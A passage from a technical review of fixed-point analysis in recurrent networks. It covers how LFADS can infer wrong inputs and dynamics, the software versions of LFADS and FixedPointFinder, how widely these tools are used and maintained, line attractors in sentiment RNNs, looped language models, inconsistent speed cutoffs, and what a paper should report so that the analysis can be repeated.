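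*Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025 as *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*) tested how this confusion affects fixed points. Versteeg and colleagues trained a network on the 3-bit memory task, simulated spikes from it, and fitted several LFADS models that differed in the penalty on inferred inputs. Some models had states almost identical to the true ones and predicted held-out neurons well, yet inferred the wrong inputs. In the example they examined, the search found no fixed points at the corners of the cube and no unstable ones anywhere. The inferred input resembled the stored memory instead of the brief pulses, so the controller was holding the memory and the generator didn't need attractors.

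Only models with accurate inputs had the expected fixed points. Strengthening the penalty made the inputs more accurate, until it was so strong that the model fitted the data poorly. Researchers cannot measure the accuracy of the inputs in most real recordings, and Versteeg and colleagues warn that settings that work on one dataset are unlikely to work on a very different one. They expect that resolving the ambiguity will require recordings from several areas at once and experiments that disturb the neurons directly.

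### Good rates from wrong dynamics

Knowing the inputs would not remove the problem entirely. In *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath (2022) simulated neurons driven by chaotic systems that receive no input. They compared a GRU generator, like the one in LFADS, with a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) generator, in which a feedforward network computes the state's velocity.

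On the three-dimensional Arneodo system, the GRU needed 10 dimensions to reconstruct the activity as well as a three-dimensional neural ODE did. Larger GRUs fitted the activity well, but the true states explained at most 69% of the variance in the GRUs' states, compared with 94% for the neural ODE. The rest of that variance was activity that the real system didn't have.

The fixed points were partly right. All the models with good reconstruction had the correct number, three, for both the Arneodo and Lorenz systems. But the eigenvalues of the large GRUs showed many extra directions in which disturbances died away, while those of the three-dimensional neural ODE mostly matched the true ones. Every model captured the central Lorenz point poorly, as few trajectories approached it. Every model also missed a distant fixed point of a third system, Rössler's, because no generator can make up for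 states that the recording never visited.

These models lacked LFADS's inferred inputs, random code and factor bottleneck, so the percentages don't apply directly to LFADS. For the later toolkit, Versteeg and colleagues tested LFADS itself on a network that stored a memory in the timing of an oscillation. As they enlarged the model, the R² for firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the share of the model's state variance explained by the true states fell from 97% to 92%. The fitted states wrongly suggested that the network stored the memory in its firing rates, and the model with the best fit was among the most misleading.

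For models fitted to real data, the toolkit includes one check for such invented activity, which tests whether a linear map can recover the model's states from its predicted firing rates. Any activity that isn't reflected in the rates is suspect. A high score doesn't guarantee correct dynamics. The abstract of a Princeton thesis, *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), reports that fitted models can reproduce the data without preserving the original network's timescales.

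Anyone who plans to search a fitted generator for fixed points should therefore first simulate a network on a similar task, with a similar number of neurons and similar firing rates, and fit LFADS to its activity in the same way. If LFADS doesn't recover the simulated network's known fixed points, there is little reason to trust the ones it yields from the real recording.

### Which version to use

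The original release used TensorFlow 1.5, which required users to define the entire computation before running any of it. Sedler and Pandarinath (2023) explain in *lfads-torch* that this made intermediate results hard to inspect, and that trying a different architecture meant editing the code. O'Shea's Run Manager simplified the setup for Matlab users but kept the same model code. Sedler later released a TensorFlow 2 version, autolfads-tf2.

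The 2023 rewrite, lfads-torch, uses PyTorch, which runs each operation immediately, making errors easier to trace. Users choose the architecture and settings in configuration files. The package includes coordinated dropout, AutoLFADS-style tuning, a choice of priors for the inferred inputs, and a choice of noise models for calcium imaging and muscle recordings. It also separates the data the encoder reads from the data the model must reconstruct, which makes it simple to hold out neurons.

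Sedler and Pandarinath checked that, with the randomness removed, lfads-torch computed the same outputs and gradients as the earlier TensorFlow 2 version. After full training, the two versions had close scores. On one maze-reaching dataset, lfads-torch scored 0.350 bits per spike on held-out neurons, compared with 0.336 for the TensorFlow 2 version. For hand velocity, its R² was 0.903, compared with 0.910.

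lfads-torch is the right choice for a new user. The JAX notebook is better for learning how the model works, and the original TensorFlow code is mainly useful for repeating an older analysis.

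## Who uses the tools and whether their results can be repeated

Users of free software don't have to register, so the evidence of who uses it is indirect, such as citations, bookmarks and the methods sections of papers. This evidence suggests that the fixed-point search method has spread more widely than the FixedPointFinder toolbox.

### Measures of use

Citations are a poor guide to who runs the code. Two papers from 2026 cite Sussillo and Barak's 2013 article, but only one used the toolbox. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues ran a version of FixedPointFinder modified for networks without input. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura wrote their own search with SciPy, a general library for scientific computing.

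Writing one's own search is easy for simple networks. Yamaguti and Nakamura's network has 100 tanh units, and its Jacobian fits on one line.

GitHub, the site that hosts the code, counts stars (bookmarks) and forks (personal copies):

| Repository | Stars | Forks | Date of count | Last change to the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation Through Dynamics | 375 | 89 | March 2025 | May 2021 |
| lfads-torch | 123 | 35 | January 2026 | December 2025 |
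| FixedPointFinder | 108 | 33 | April 2026 | July 2024 |

A star takes one click and doesn't show that anyone ran the code. Maheswaranathan and Ramasesh's RENN has 158 stars but had only 43 downloads in a month from PyPI, the main index of Python packages. FixedPointFinder has no comparable download figure because its users copy the repository directly. Its stars rose from 100 in August 2025 to 108 in April 2026, which at least shows that people were still finding it.

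The teaching notebooks have more than three times as many stars as FixedPointFinder, but they also cover LFADS and methods of training RNNs, so the stars don't measure interest in fixed points alone. There is little direct evidence of classroom use. A Stanford University page for a talk by Sussillo lists the 2013 article and the 2016 LFADS paper as references, but a speaker's own reading list is weak evidence of wider teaching.

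Reimplementations are better evidence, because someone thought the method was worth coding again. BrainPy, a package for simulating brain models, has a slow-point finder that its developers say was inspired by the Google Research notebooks. canns, a package for studying continuous attractor networks, has a class named FixedPointFinder that works on BrainPy models. rnntoolkit has a class of the same name for PyTorch, which stores its results in a FixedPoints object, as Golub and Sussillo's toolbox does. People who use these packages may never visit the original repository.

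LFADS has spread through variants. Sedler and Pandarinath list versions for muscle recordings, calcium imaging and brain–computer interfaces. Pandarinath co-wrote all the papers they cite for these versions, so much of the development has stayed close to the original group.

### An application to text

Most of the examples so far used artificial tasks or neural recordings. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to a standard machine-learning problem, deciding whether a review is positive or negative. Golub and Sussillo were co-authors.

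They trained four types of RNN: a plain one, a GRU, an LSTM and the update-gate RNN, a simpler gated design. They trained each type separately on three datasets: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each of the 12 combinations, they analysed the network that did best on validation data.

The search set the input to zero and started from states that the networks reached while processing text. It found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, these points lay along a curve aligned with the network's output weights. Two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in this LSTM's states, whereas the states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more dimensions.

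Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the curve was an approximate line attractor, a one-dimensional counterpart of the sheet of slow points in Sussillo and Barak's moving-average network. The state's position along the line stored the evidence so far. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "bad" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect.

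The linearised network shows why this amounts to addition. Suppose the network reads a word x when k words remain. The word's effect on the final state is approximately

Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · J_inp x)

J_inp is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the input, so J_inp x is the word's immediate effect. The left eigenvector ℓₐ determines how much of that effect enters mode a, the right eigenvector rₐ gives the direction the state moves, and λₐᵏ is the fraction of the effect that remains at the end.

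The slowest mode had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of roughly 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, about 84% of the first word's effect remains in the slowest mode, but only about 17% remains in the next two. In the slowest mode, λᵏ therefore stays close to 1 wherever a word appears, so the network adds up the words and their order has little effect.

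A bag-of-words classifier does the same thing explicitly: it gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. If the explanation is right, the RNNs should be only slightly more accurate than this much simpler model. The test accuracies fit that prediction:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Plain RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
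| Update-gate RNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat all four RNNs. The gated networks had a clear advantage only on Yelp, where they were 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points better.

Other checks gave mixed results. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network from states it had visited and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps, as expected for a line attractor. The linear approximation around the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of around 10% of the state's size, but this is a lenient test when the state changes slowly. The errors accumulated over whole reviews, and the linearised LSTM classified much worse than the real one. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the poor result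 came from errors in the approximation, not from a need for nonlinear computation.

The line appeared across architectures and datasets, although the plain RNN trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that words such as "not" briefly push the network's state off the line, which changes the effect of the words that follow. Adding such effects to bag-of-words models recovered more than 90% of the RNN's advantage over them.

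Most language models today are transformers that pass each word through a stack of different layers, so they have no single update rule to search for fixed points. Looped language models are an exception, because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of them for 128 loops on 256 mathematics problems and took the final state as an approximate fixed point. Three models settled quickly, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer in the loop had its own fixed point, so the state went round the same cycle on every pass. Minimising q might also reveal saddles. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reviews other studies that found orbits and slow drifts. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses fixed points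 to train and run looped models with fewer resources, but reports that researchers disagree on whether such models should learn them. A fixed point can also be a wrong answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) describes a case in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent puzzle solver, where the state lingered at a misleading attractor before jumping to the correct one.

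### Upkeep and review

Anyone who wants to repeat these analyses needs code that still runs. As of April 2026, Golub and Sussillo's repository had not changed since July 2024. Golub wrote nearly all of the code, so its upkeep depends largely on one person. Users have opened only eight issues, and those that Golub closed had stayed open for 11 months on average. Most of the 36 proposed changes came from a program that suggests newer versions of the packages the code relies on.

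FixedPointFinder supports TensorFlow only up to version 2.8. Anyone whose network needs a later version must either keep an old TensorFlow installation in a separate environment or move the network to PyTorch.

A more serious problem is that package upgrades in 2022 and 2023 broke FixedPointFinder's tests. Golub and Sussillo report this in the README and say the rest of the code should be fully usable. The tests ran the toolbox on networks with known fixed points and compared the results with the stored answers. A new user can instead run the 3-bit memory example and check that the toolbox finds eight attractors. This is a weaker test, because the example trains a new network and has no stored list of fixed points to compare against.

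Release numbers don't identify the current code either. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of FixedPointFinder*, the latest release dates from around the start of 2023, more than a year before the code was last changed. It was the first release for Python 3.

FixedPointFinder passed peer review at the Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS), which reviews research software along with a short paper about it. Under JOSS's current *Review criteria*, reviewers install the software and confirm that its main functions work. They also check the licence, the documentation, the installation instructions and whether there is some way to test the code. These criteria may be stricter than those of 2018. For example, JOSS now expects at least six months of public development, whereas Golub and Sussillo submitted their toolbox 19 days after creating its repository. One reviewer examined it, and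 the paper appeared about six weeks after submission.

That review is good evidence that the toolbox worked in 2018 with the software of the time. It does not cover the Python 3 code, which came later, or subsequent changes to the libraries the toolbox depends on. It also does not check the settings that later users choose.

Of the related projects, lfads-torch is the best maintained, with changes as recent as December 2025. The Google Research notebooks have not changed since May 2021, and Google Research says they are not an officially supported product. One of them runs through the analysis of the toy model in Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's 2020 paper, which is useful for anyone repeating that work.

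### Why the same cutoff can mean different things

Two groups can use the same code and still disagree about what counts as a fixed point. Let Δ be the change in the state over one step, and N the number of units. The RENN code defines q, the measure of how fast the state changes, as ½‖Δ‖², as does *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of neural computation. Yamaguti and Nakamura leave out the ½. The 2019 sentiment study used ‖Δ‖²/N, although its first author also co-wrote RENN.

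All three definitions are zero at exactly the same states, so the choice makes no difference to a true fixed point. It matters for slow points, because a cutoff decides which of them to keep. Take a network of 256 units and the sentiment study's cutoff of 10⁻⁸:

‖Δ‖²/256 = 10⁻⁸

‖Δ‖² = 2.56 × 10⁻⁶

½‖Δ‖² = 1.28 × 10⁻⁶

A reader who applied 10⁻⁸ to ½‖Δ‖² would set a limit 128 times stricter. They would reject every point that moves more than 0.00014 per step, whereas the original limit allows up to 0.0016.

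The next table shows several cutoffs on the same scale, assuming 256 units wherever the definition divides by N. Jamkhandi and colleagues call their cutoffs speed tolerances, and the table treats them as cutoffs on q.

| Source | Definition of q | Cutoff | Equivalent limit on ½‖Δ‖² | Fastest accepted point, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainPy (default) | ‖Δ‖²/N | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.05 |
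| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | ‖Δ‖²/N | 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0016 |
| *JEDI*, motor cortex | ‖Δ‖² | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Yamaguti and Nakamura | ‖Δ‖² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| *JEDI*, simulated memory task | ‖Δ‖² | 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

These numbers wouldn't be fully comparable even with a common definition, because step length differs between the studies. One step is a word in the sentiment study and a millisecond in Yamaguti and Nakamura's. Halving the step length in a simulation of a continuous-time network roughly halves Δ and reduces q to about a quarter, although the network's dynamics are the same.

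Numerical precision also limits how small the cutoff can usefully be. In single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, a number between 0.5 and 1 can change only in steps of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If one such number in the state changes, ‖Δ‖² is at least about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, so a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵ effectively requires every such number to stay the same.

Some researchers avoid a fixed cutoff. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) started from 1,000 states and accepted points whose speed was orders of magnitude below the network's normal speed. This is sensible because a ratio of speeds depends much less on the number of units or the length of a step, though "orders of magnitude" still needs a number. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025)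 kept the 100 slowest of about 1,000 points for its eigenvalue analysis, a rule that selects 100 points even if none of them is slow.

The choice of cutoff doesn't always affect the conclusion. Maheswaranathan and colleagues got similar results with other cutoffs, and Yamaguti and Nakamura's fixed points had q below 10⁻¹⁸, far under their cutoff. Readers learn more when a paper reports such checks as well as the cutoff.

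### What a paper should report

To let someone else repeat a fixed-point analysis, a paper needs to provide:

- the trained weights, since training again may produce a different network
- the exact commit of the code, any modifications to it, and the library versions and numerical precision
- the constant input used in the search
- the number of starting states, where they came from and any noise added to them
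- the formula for q and the length of a time step
- the cutoffs for q, for merging nearby points and for dropping distant ones
- the random seeds for training and for choosing the starting states

Yamaguti and Nakamura's methods section is a good example for several of these. For each rhythm, they searched with zero input from the network's average state during that rhythm and from five copies of that state with small random changes. They also give the optimiser, the cutoff and the formula for q. For *JEDI*, a reader would also need the modified toolbox. An LFADS study should also report the bin width, the penalties and the number of inferred inputs, because these can change which dynamics the model infers.

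A reader who has the weights and settings can check the analysis of one network, but the evidence is mixed on whether another network trained on the same task would work in the same way. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* cites work in which networks trained on the same task had different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. But Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms and found that the networks switched in different ways. In some networks, largely the same units produced the two fastest rhythms, while in others the overlap was much smaller.

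Their detailed fixed-point analysis covers only one of the 20 networks, which they chose because its two fastest rhythms shared many units. The search found a different unstable fixed point for each rhythm. The eigenvalues predicted oscillations at 27.7 and 34.4 cycles per second, and the network produced 26.6 and 32.0 when running freely. This is good evidence about how that network switches between the two rhythms. Repeating the search on the other 19 would show how common the mechanism is.
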